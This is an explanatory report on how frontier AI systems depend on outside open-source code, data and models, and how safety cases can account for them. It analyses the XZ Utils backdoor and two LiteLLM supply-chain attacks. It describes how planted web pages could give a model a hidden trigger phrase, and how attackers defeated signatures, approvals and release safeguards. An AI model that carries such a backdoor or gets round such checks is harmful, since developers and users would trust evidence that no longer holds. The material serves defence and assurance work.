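# Open-source components in frontier AI systems and how safety cases account for them

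## What frontier AI systems take from open communities, and what a safety case is

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, together with the software that turns a model into a product such as a chatbot or coding agent. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none makes every part itself. Developers train models on text that other people wrote, run code that volunteers, universities and competitors publish for anyone to use, and sometimes start from a model that another firm has released. An outside component is any code, data, model or tool in the system or its development pipeline that the developer did not make.

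Before a frontier AI system goes into use, its developer may have to show that it is safe enough. One established way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote them for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms long before anyone wrote one for a language model. In a frontier AI system, part of the argument has to rest on outside components that the developer often cannot fully inspect.

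### From web crawl to release

A company training a new language model starts with data, most of it from the public web. It can run its own crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, or download a public collection such as Common Crawl. Anthropic ran its own crawler for its Claude 4 models, according to the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compiled on the company's disclosures. Anthropic also used non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated internally. It treats the names of its largest public datasets as proprietary.

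Training data shape a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The product includes a saved file of these parameters, called a checkpoint, but not the training text itself, except for passages the model has memorised.

Outside data can also change without notice. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a study from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out that a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates, or a vendor may change how it cleans its files. The next dataset then differs from the last even though the version number is the same. It is even harder to trace which models a dataset has affected. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an open collection of five billion image-text pairs used to train the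 image generator Stable Diffusion. Nobody could list all the other models trained on it.

A tokenizer then turns the text into numbers. It consists of software and a vocabulary file, which split the text into the words and word fragments a language model reads and match each one to an entry in a numbered list. Many developers use an open library for this, such as the one from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public hub for open models. The list has to be the same in training and in use. If entry 4,012 stood for "cat" during training and stands for "tax" afterwards, the model receives nonsense. The tokenizer therefore shapes the model during training and is also part of the finished product.

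To train the model, the company needs a framework, usually PyTorch or JAX, which works out how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text. The framework relies on a communication library that combines the results from many chips, and on the chip maker's drivers. None of this software is in the finished checkpoint, but it affects the parameter values stored there. For example, a driver update that changes how a chip carries out one arithmetic operation can alter the outcome of training. Some of the software is also in the product, because companies often build their training machines and customer-facing servers from the same prepackaged software image.

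A developer can skip the most expensive part of training by borrowing a checkpoint. There is no shortage of them. The Hugging Face hub alone held over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank. What the borrower takes over depends on the method:

- In fine-tuning, the developer trains the borrowed checkpoint further on a smaller dataset. The original parameters, more or less altered, end up inside the product. In a cheaper variant the developer leaves them frozen and trains a small add-on file, which works properly only with the exact checkpoint it was trained on.
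- In merging, the developer combines the parameters of several checkpoints without any new training, and the result inherits from all of them.
- In distillation, a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher's parameters stay out of the product, and its influence is confined to training.

Developers who build on another developer's open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, rarely learn what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open-weight releases, and none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

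Once a candidate checkpoint exists, the company tests it with an evaluation harness, which is software that runs the model on thousands of questions and scores its answers. Two widely used open-source harnesses are lm-eval-harness and Stanford's HELM. A harness only produces evidence about the model. Customers never run it, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Unlike a fault in a training library, a fault in a harness is dangerous because the developer will be wrong about the model and may release a checkpoint that it would otherwise have held back.

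The last component is the serving software, which loads the checkpoint and answers customers' requests. The open-source engine vLLM is a common choice. Serving software is part of the product, and it too can change the model's behaviour. Engineers often quantise a model before release, storing its parameters at lower precision to save memory and gain speed. The quantised file usually keeps the old name, though its answers can be measurably less accurate on some tasks. Developers also add guardrails, which are filters that block or rewrite some outputs. Tests of the original checkpoint therefore measure a slightly different system from the one customers use, and someone has to show that the difference does not matter.

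### 48 projects, 392 million lines

To find out how much code all this involves, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack, a set of open-source projects that could take a model from raw data to a running service. They first listed the roles to fill, such as training orchestrator or model registry, then used a large language model to propose candidates for each role, with references. They kept only the candidates whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog or a paper about a working system. After checking that every role had at least one project, they fixed each of the 48 remaining projects at a released version.

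They then used each programming language's package manager to work out which packages the 48 projects need. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. A package that enters a system only because another package needs it is a transitive dependency, and the researchers found 11,508 of these. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, for a total of roughly 392 million. Engineers who pick these projects also bring in nearly four times as much code that they didn't choose.

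Most of the chosen code has little to do with AI itself. Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to what Cesarano and Monperrus call the cross-cutting substrate, the software that packages, builds and deploys programs and collects their logs. Data pipelines, training and serving all run on it, so an attacker who gets into one piece of it can reach all three.

This is a typical stack, not any particular laboratory's. A frontier developer has probably replaced some of the 48 with its own software and may use others that are not on the list. The count leaves out some code that the stack relies on. For projects written in C and C++, which include much of the speed-critical code in AI, it covers only direct dependencies, and the dependency graph omits the graphics drivers and operating-system functions that programs call while running. The count also includes many lines that will never run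 in a given product. It is therefore reliable only to an order of magnitude. It puts the total in the hundreds of millions of lines, most of which nobody at the company chose.

### Code that people can read and parameters that they cannot

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the files in an AI system into symbolic artifacts and trained artifacts. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, prompt templates, software images and server settings, contain explicit instructions written by a person or a program, and a competent reader can work out from the contents what the file will do. Trained artifacts are checkpoints and everything derived from them, including fine-tuning add-ons and quantised copies. Learned numbers determine their behaviour, and no one can infer it by inspecting the file alone.

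Reading the whole reference stack would take one person 37 years, at one line per second for eight hours every day. The practical advantage of readable files is that an engineer can compare two versions of a library and see which forty lines changed, or search the whole stack for a function known to be dangerous. If an engineer finds a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by an attacker) in a library, they can point to the lines responsible. Comparing two versions of a checkpoint yields billions of slightly different numbers. To learn how the model's behaviour changed, the engineer has to run it, and can test only a small share of the possible inputs.

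### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

Software engineers have good tools for keeping track of other people's files. One is the hash, a short value computed from a file, often 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. If a company records a library's hash when it approves the library, it can check later that the copy on its servers is still the same.

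A digital signature ties a file to a publisher. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone holding the secret key signed exactly this file, but it is not evidence that the file is harmless or that the right person held the key. Attackers sometimes get control of a trusted project's release process, as happened in early 2026 with LiteLLM, a library for calling language models.

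A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and their relationships. It does not assess the quality of those components. The US government recognised the importance of SBOMs in 2021. According to RUSI, buyers who can see what is inside a product can find out sooner whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

All three work on checkpoints, because a checkpoint is a file that anyone can hash, sign and list. Ordinary software with a reproducible build allows a further check. An independent party can compile the same source code in the same environment and should get an identical file, so a different hash reveals tampering. Trained models lack this check because training does not repeat exactly. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and on a large cluster of chips that order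 varies from run to run. Over millions of steps these small differences grow, and two honest runs of the same recipe end with different parameters.

Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker who controls the training cluster can plant a backdoor in a checkpoint that still has all the right paperwork. Training does not repeat exactly, so nobody can expose the attack by rerunning it and comparing hashes. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of where, from what and by which process a file was built, still requires trusting whoever signs it. They list verifiability as one of four gaps, alongside versioning, observability and traceability, and suggest narrowing it by using hash checks for steps that do repeat exactly, such as preparing the data or quantising the model, and relying on attestation only for the training run. That seems sensible, though most of the model's behaviour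 comes from the training run.

### A safety case in miniature

Hashes and signatures can be used to check files, but a safety case has to address how a system behaves. Researchers have published several outlines of what a safety case for a frontier model might look like. A small invented example can show the basic parts.

Suppose a developer must argue that an assistant it wants to release will not help people make chemical weapons. The claim is that the assistant refuses at least 99 of every 100 requests for such help, whoever makes them. The evidence is a test in which chemists wrote 2,000 requests and the assistant refused 1,996. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the 2,000 requests resemble what real users would try, the test harness scored the answers correctly, and the tested assistant is the one customers will get.

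A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false even though the evidence for it is sound. In the example, somebody may have planted pages on the public web so that a model trained on them complies with any request containing a certain odd phrase. None of the chemists' requests contained the phrase, so the count of 1,996 would still be correct, but the claim would be false for anyone who knows the phrase. Running the same 2,000 requests again would not help, but the developer could search the training data for planted pages, add a filter that does not depend on the model, or narrow the claim to requests of the kind it tested.

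The defeater here came from an outside component, the crawled data, and each step in the argument depends on other outside components. The scoring depends on a harness that the developer may have downloaded. Whether customers get the model that passed the test depends on the serving software and the tool used to quantise the checkpoint.

Assurance credit is the support that evidence about a component is allowed to give a claim in the safety case. A matching hash for the training library counts toward the claim that nobody swapped the library after the developer approved it, but not toward the claim that the library was clean when it was approved. Much of the difficulty with outside components comes from treating evidence that a component is unchanged as evidence that it was clean in the first place.

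### How little developers disclose

An outsider who wants to check such an argument first has to know what the parts are. The most systematic record of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored AI companies since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, partly because the test was stricter, with 55 new indicators and only 9 unchanged. But in some cases companies also disclosed less. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, had published its training compute in 2024 and no longer did.

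Scores are lowest in the areas that involve outside components. Companies earned an average of 31% of the available points on how they acquire their data and 15% on the data's properties, such as size and languages. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points on data properties. Seven of the 13 disclosed which other models theirs derives from. IBM was the only company to release code that others could use to train and run its model, and its total of 95 points is the highest in the index's history.

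Companies are little more open about how they test their models than about what goes into them. Twelve companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. Only IBM did so for risk tests. No company adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had seen the answers.

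Developers that release a model's parameters are not always open about the rest. According to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but DeepSeek scored only 32 points and Alibaba 26. None of the index's 100 indicators covers a list of the software packages behind a model. The closest covers training code, and only IBM met it. There is no public score for disclosure of the thousands of packages in a stack like the one Cesarano and Monperrus measured.

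The index describes the companies' main models as of May 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Disclosure about data may have improved since then, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties for non-compliance from August 2026.

The index also measures what companies publish, and a company may know much more about its own suppliers, though how much more is hard to say. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by a British innovation firm and an Oxford University cyber security centre, drew on a workshop with people from government, industry and startups. Of the participants, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, in fields from finance to logistics, so it is weak evidence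 about frontier laboratories, which have more staff and more reason to examine their supply chains. But even a complete list of a laboratory's components would contain only names, versions and hashes. A safety case needs statements about what those components do, which raises the question of what a developer may claim about a part it did not build.

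## XZ Utils and LiteLLM: two compromised libraries

The weakest claim a developer can make about a library is that it came from the official source. In 2024 an attacker put malicious code into official releases of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. In 2026 attackers did the same to the LiteLLM library, twice in seven months. In all three cases, checking that the files came from the official source would not have stopped users from installing the malicious code.

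### XZ Utils, 2024

Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, and many programs rely on its library, liblzma, to compress and unpack files. For years one volunteer maintained the project. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful patches. Over the next two years or so, Jia Tan gained permission to change the code directly and then to publish releases.

Andres Freund, an engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. In March 2024 he noticed that remote logins to a machine running a development version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time. Failed logins took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He first suspected Debian's packaging, but the fault was in the official XZ releases (Freund, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). The first bad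 version, 5.6.0, came out in late February and the second, 5.6.1, on 9 March (Hackaday, *Security Alert*, 2024). Freund posted his findings to a public security mailing list on 29 March, before most Linux distributions had adopted either version.

The attacker had split the backdoor in two. Most of it was in the public repository, where the project keeps its source code, disguised as compressed test files. The instruction that activated it was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that distributions download and build from. That instruction took effect only when someone built a package for certain Linux distributions. Freund thought this was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

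The target was OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on Linux, and systemd's library needs liblzma. An attacker could therefore reach one of the most closely watched programs through a transitive dependency that OpenSSH's developers had never chosen.

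### What an inventory, a signature and a review would have shown

An accurate SBOM for an affected server would have listed liblzma 5.6.1. Until 29 March, that entry would have given no reason for concern. From that day on, a company could have used its SBOMs to find affected machines by searching for the version number. The SBOM would have had to describe the distribution's modified OpenSSH, because a list based on the original project would not include liblzma.

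In the discussion that followed Freund's message, Liguori (2024) judged that the malicious maintainer clearly had access to the project's signing key and advised against trusting even the project's older archives. If he was right, the attacker could have given the malicious archives a valid signature, so checking signatures would not have helped either.

Code review had a better chance, though not in its usual form. The activating instruction was not in the repository, so a reviewer could not have found it there. The test files were, but they looked like ordinary compressed data, some of it deliberately damaged, as one would expect in a compression project. No test in version 5.6.0 used them. A reviewer who asked what each new file was for might have noticed this, but few people review a compression library's test data so closely.

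Comparing the release archive with the repository would have exposed the extra instruction. But archives for projects of this type normally contain files that the repository lacks, because the maintainer generates build scripts before packing the archive. A reviewer would have had to find one malicious line among many legitimate differences.

A safety case could therefore have cited an accurate inventory, a valid signature and a clean ordinary review of the repository while the backdoor was in place. These were evidence of narrow facts, such as which version was installed, but they did not support a claim that the library was safe. The backdoor was discovered only through an unrelated performance problem.

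### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program call more than a hundred language-model services in a single format. Companies also run it as a gateway, a server that passes their staff's requests on to OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The gateway holds the access keys for all those services, so whoever breaks into it gets every key.

On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* puts the uploads at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC. Both versions stole passwords and access keys. The second ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. This made it more dangerous but also led to its discovery, because a fault in the malware crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI company, whose staff investigated and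 raised the alarm at 11:48.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM packages were available. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), gave a figure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is the better one, since PyPI ran the registry and carried out the quarantine, and its timeline has the first user report arriving 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload.

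In that time users downloaded the two malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI used this number to estimate how many users accept whatever version is newest. Users normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. That comes to roughly 258,000 installations over the period, so the malicious versions made up nearly half. The rest were safe mostly because users had asked for a specific older version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, were also safe because the image fixes the versions of its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

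#### How the attackers got the publishing credentials

Attackers probably compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran to check software for known vulnerabilities. A group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy five days earlier. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a poisoned copy ran during a scan and read the publishing credentials. They name three weaknesses that made this possible. All the steps in the build system shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the publishing step. Those secrets were long-lived passwords that an attacker could use from anywhere. The system also installed the newest version of Trivy each time instead of a fixed one.

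The exact route is still uncertain. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined the build logs and found that every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed the clean version of Trivy, 0.69.3. The poisoned version may have reached a developer's laptop or another build job by a different channel. Boost Security treats the link to Trivy as a working hypothesis. It also counted more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could access, including database passwords and cloud account keys, although the job only had to look for vulnerabilities.

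The attackers also controlled a LiteLLM maintainer's GitHub account. At 12:49 UTC, while the packages were still on PyPI, that account closed the public warning on the project's page without comment. Automated accounts then filled the thread with messages such as "Thanks, that helped!"; Boost Security counted 293 of these among 334 comments. To anyone checking the project's page for news of the attack, the issue would have appeared resolved.

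The public repository contained no malicious code. "If you only audited the repo, you'd have seen nothing," according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from the company mozilla.ai. A simpler warning sign was that the two versions appeared on PyPI without a matching release on GitHub. The developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed this out and noted that another hijacked package, Axios, showed the same pattern a week later.

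#### Mercor

The best-known victim was Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write and grade training data for several AI laboratories. At the end of March it confirmed a security incident connected to the LiteLLM compromise and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. According to press reports in early April, Meta paused its work with Mercor while investigating. OpenAI continued its projects but looked into whether its training data had been exposed, and said its users' data were not affected. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

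An extortion group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen and put up for sale several terabytes of Mercor's files, including source code and recordings of interviews. Mercor confirmed an incident but did not confirm the group's account of what was taken.

Training data stolen in the Mercor breach could show competitors how a laboratory trained its model, which is mainly a commercial problem. Someone with the same access might also have changed the data before delivery, which would bear directly on the model's safety. Evidence of what was stolen does not show whether anyone altered Mercor's copy. To check that, a laboratory would need hashes recorded before the intrusion or a fresh inspection of the data.

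#### The certificates

When the attack happened, LiteLLM advertised two common security credentials. A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company followed its own security controls over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. LiteLLM had obtained both through a compliance startup that critics accused of producing misleading evidence for its customers and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. The startup denied the allegations. After the attack, LiteLLM announced that it would seek both credentials again with a different firm, Vanta, and have independent auditors verify the work.

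Even if the allegations are false, the certificates deserved little weight in a safety case for a product that used LiteLLM. They cover how a company manages security in general, and auditors sample its controls over a period rather than examining each release. A customer could reasonably have taken them as a sign that LiteLLM had a process for managing passwords, but not as evidence about version 1.82.8.

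### How provenance attestation works

In the months after March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* listed the changes: tests and security scans now ran in isolated environments, releases came from a separate repository, trusted publishing replaced the long-lived PyPI password, and LiteLLM signed its Docker images. Security specialists usually recommend these measures. The idea behind them is that the registry and the user check which automated process produced the file, rather than trust anyone who holds a password.

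For a project on GitHub it works roughly as follows:

1. A maintainer starts a release. GitHub runs the project's release workflow, a script stored in a repository, on a temporary machine.
2. GitHub gives the running job a short-lived identity token. This is a signed statement of which workflow is running, in which repository and from which version of the code.
3. The job presents the token to PyPI. If it matches the workflow that the maintainers registered beforehand, PyPI issues an upload credential that expires within minutes. This is trusted publishing, and it leaves no permanent password to steal.
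4. To sign the package, the job presents its token to Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Sigstore issues a certificate linking a new, temporary key to the workflow's identity. The job signs the package's hash with the key and then discards it.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. A user can later check that the file matches the hash and that the expected workflow signed it.

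The signed statement from the last two steps is a provenance attestation. Its value depends on how hard it would be to forge, which a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades. Build level 1 requires only that a provenance statement exist, so anyone who controls the build could have made it up. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the statement. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing secrets out of reach of the build's own steps.

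This would have helped in March. The attackers used a stolen password to upload their files straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system. If the project had used trusted publishing and revoked its old passwords, there would have been no working password to steal. PyPI adds that attestations let users notice when a release has not come through a project's normal workflow. But even a perfect level 3 attestation describes only how a file was built, not whether the source code was safe or the people who approved the build were trustworthy.

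### LiteLLM in October 2026

Seven months later, another attacker used LiteLLM's rebuilt release process to publish a malicious version. Jensen and Wang (2026) reconstructed the attack for LiteLLM in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. They say their account replaces the company's earlier updates, some of which turned out to be wrong.

The incident began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Colleagues quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

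The internal tool needed access to GitHub so that AI agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. An account that could only propose changes would have been enough, but the tool held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. On 10 October, more than four months after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the tool and copied the token, gaining full control of every repository. The token also bypassed the extra login check that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes, because it counted as already verified.

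The attacker then ran workflows in LiteLLM's repositories that collected other secrets, including two engineers' tokens. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, traced this activity to eleven days before the malicious release. Anyone watching for unfamiliar workflows would have had time to stop the attack.

Only a few people could approve changes, which stopped the attacker for a while. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository, but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and made the change directly.

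The attacker also had to get past LiteLLM's release rule, which normally requires an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the company's office, to approve it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention.

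Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI packages were frozen by 13:23, about an hour and three quarters after the release. The Docker images remained available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker account.

The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean digest of the incident, explains that this figure includes automatic copies made by mirror sites and build systems, so it is not a count of infected machines. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). By 26 October no organisation had publicly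 confirmed a breach linked to the release. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. The October attacker remained unidentified.

### What the signature on version 1.107.0 was worth

LiteLLM said its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, so a customer who checked it on the Docker image would have confirmed that the image came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

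It is not established whether the Python packages for version 1.107.0 had attestations on PyPI, which has since removed the release. Trusted publishing can attach one to each package automatically. An attestation would probably have looked normal, because it would have identified LiteLLM's release repository and workflow, which did run. The altered workflow fetched the malicious code from another repository, and a standard PyPI attestation identifies the workflow without listing everything it downloads. An automatic check that the publisher was the expected one would therefore have passed. A careful reader with access to the release repository could have followed the attestation to the exact version of the workflow and found the change.

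After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a separate repository to keep the publishing credentials away from the rest of its code. That made sense, but it also made the connection between the identity in the signature and the code in the package less direct. Users who want to know what they are installing need to be able to trace the package to its source as well as its publisher.

The release did not match its public source. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the source package with LiteLLM's repository. The public code labelled 1.107.0 contained the version number 1.108.0. The package more closely matched a later state of the code, but with five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. The fifth added a line that brought in the malicious files,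 and that line was not in any public version of LiteLLM's code.

As with XZ, comparing the release with the repository would have exposed the attack, but the telltale line was mixed in with harmless differences. A project can make this comparison much more useful by ensuring that its releases normally match their public source exactly, so that any difference is worth investigating.

LiteLLM had several security controls, including restricted approvals, separate engineers' accounts and a protected release repository. In its first notice it wrote that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls", but the controls were not independent. The organisation's owner could override the restrictions and reach the secrets behind the others, so a single stolen token was enough to defeat them all. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several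 safeguards or pieces of evidence at once. A safety case that counted each control as separate support for the release would have greatly overstated the strength of that support.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, and since mid-November it has signed releases with temporary keys of the kind Sigstore issues. This removes a stored key that an attacker could steal, but it would not have prevented the October release, because an attacker who controls the pipeline can request a temporary key as easily as use a stored one.

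### Which countermeasures would have worked

The three attacks are different enough to test the usual advice against.

| Measure | XZ Utils, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on a version chosen earlier | Works until the next upgrade | Works until the next upgrade | Works until the next upgrade |
| Waiting three days before updating | Too short by weeks | Works | Works |
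| Rebuilding from the public repository and comparing | Reveals a difference | Reveals a difference | Reveals a difference |
| Trusted publishing | No help, because the attacker was a maintainer | Blocks the stolen password | No help, because the attacker controlled the pipeline |

Pinning a package means telling the installer to use one exact version. It takes little effort and would have protected almost everyone in both LiteLLM attacks. PyPI recommends also using a lock file, which records the hash of every package as well as its version, so that nobody can substitute a different file under the same version number. The hash does not protect a developer who chooses a bad version. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *LiteLLM supply chain attack and securing Python dependencies* notes that the March packages were real PyPI uploads with valid hashes. A developer who updated the lock file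 that morning would have pinned the malicious version.

Pinning also has to cover every way software is delivered. LiteLLM's Docker users were safe in March, but in October those who pulled the image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" received the malicious version, because those labels move to each new release. After March, LiteLLM had made its numbered Docker labels unchangeable. This protected older versions but didn't stop the attacker from publishing a new one.

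Many installers can now enforce a waiting period by rejecting any package younger than a set age. PyPI uses three days as its example, while the Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests seven for companies that keep their own copy of the registry. Either period would have been long enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were gone within three hours in both attacks, but too short for XZ. When Freund reported the XZ backdoor, the first bad version had been out for about a month and the second for almost three weeks.

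The delay helps only if someone finds the problem in the meantime. In March, a company found it after installing the new version on the day it appeared. If every company waited three days, fewer would discover malware this way, and the work of finding it would fall to researchers who scan new packages without using them. These researchers do catch a lot of malware. After trusted researchers reported telnyx, another package attacked in the same campaign, PyPI quarantined it automatically, though this still took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

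Waiting also delays fixes. FutureSearch, the company that caught the March attack, became wary of new LiteLLM versions and usually stayed a release or two behind. It later deployed a version with a billing bug that LiteLLM had fixed three weeks earlier. Delaying security fixes is more serious. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. It now plans to give customers of a private registry the most serious fixes before it makes them public. PyPI advises combining a waiting period with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already exempt security updates from the delay. The exemption is sensible, but an attacker could exploit it by passing off a malicious release as an urgent fix.

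Reproducible builds, which are checked by rebuilding the software and comparing the result, are the only measure in the table that would have exposed all three attacks, provided the checker started from the public repository. Starting from the release archive would have failed for XZ, because the archive itself contained the activating instruction and two honest builds of it would have matched.

It is also the most demanding measure. The project has to remove every source of variation from its builds, such as timestamps, and someone independent has to do the rebuild before users install the file. A match does not rule out malicious code in the repository. Most of the XZ backdoor was already in the repository, and the attacker, as a trusted maintainer, could have added the rest at a greater risk of being noticed. The measure therefore works best with careful review of the source, since it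 guarantees that users run the code that reviewers read.

**Narrow credentials.** Trusted publishing closed the route that the March attackers used, but the October attacker bypassed it. Giving each tool only the access it needed would have been a more general remedy in both cases. Trivy did not need the publishing password. If the agent tool had held a token that could only propose changes, the attacker could only have proposed changes with the key leaked in May, and the release repository's restricted approvals had already proved able to stop such a proposal. Cancelling the leaked key in May would have been even simpler.

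Release safeguards also have to withstand misuse of the project's most powerful account. LiteLLM's physical approval device was a strong control in principle, but a single owner could turn it off, so it was only as secure as that owner's token. Requiring a second owner to approve changes to the release rules would have made it stronger. A company that uses LiteLLM cannot make the maintainers adopt these safeguards and usually cannot check whether they have. It can control how quickly new versions reach its machines and what secrets those machines hold at that point.

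## How frontier developers vet outside code

A company can decide which open-source packages reach its machines, even though it does not control the projects that produce them. Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how it makes that decision. Most of the measures it describes are meant to stop intruders from stealing models. Anyone writing a safety case must also show that outside code has not altered the model or distorted its tests, and the same measures are much weaker evidence of that.

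### Anthropic's package admission system

Anthropic's security engineers used to review every new open-source package by hand. One of them, Ziyad Edher, told Socket, which sells package-screening software, that each review took 15 minutes and the team did five to ten a day. Updates to packages already in use added to the work, and researchers who wanted to try something new had to wait.

Socket's software now does most of the vetting. When an engineer requests a package through an internal tool, Socket analyses it and returns security scores. If the scores meet preset thresholds, the package is approved automatically. Otherwise a person reviews it. Socket says this has cut manual review by 95%, and Edher thought the software was probably better at reviewing packages than he was by the time he reached his seventh of the day.

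The 95% figure comes from a case study by Socket, the vendor, and measures labour saved. A safety case would benefit more from knowing how many malicious packages get through, which Socket does not report. A developer could estimate this by mixing known malicious packages into the real requests and counting how many the system approves.

An approval process also has to be hard to bypass. In April 2025, Edher and his colleague Chris Norman presented a tool called Dependant at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference. It enforces Anthropic's rules on dependencies at the network level, according to the conference programme (BSidesSF, 2025). Each programming language has its own installer, and researchers run them on many kinds of machine. But installers normally fetch packages over the network, so a check there works whatever settings a machine has. The check does not cover code that arrives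 another way, such as a file someone copies into the company's repository.

Dependant controls which packages can enter the clusters where Anthropic trains its models and the clusters that run them for customers. *Scalably Securing Third-party Dependencies in Large Codebases* (Edher and Norman, 2025) argues that provenance standards such as SLSA are not enough for this, because they cover a package's origin but not its contents. It cites the XZ backdoor, which came from a genuine maintainer.

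According to Trail of Bits' *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions* (2025), people who install a package assume that they typed the right name, that the real maintainers published the package, that it matches the public source code, and that the maintainers are honest. Provenance attestations don't protect someone who types the name of a malicious lookalike.

SLSA is also hard to rely on in a research environment because it works only if the project that makes the package adopts it. A researcher who wants to test a small university library the same day cannot wait for its author to rebuild the release process. Anthropic can, however, screen the contents of a package without cooperation from the people who wrote it.

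Screening would probably have been much more likely to catch the attack on LiteLLM than the one on XZ, though this is a matter of judgement. The March 2026 LiteLLM packages stole credentials openly, which scanners look for, while XZ's malicious code was disguised as test files.

### Stealing a model and tampering with one

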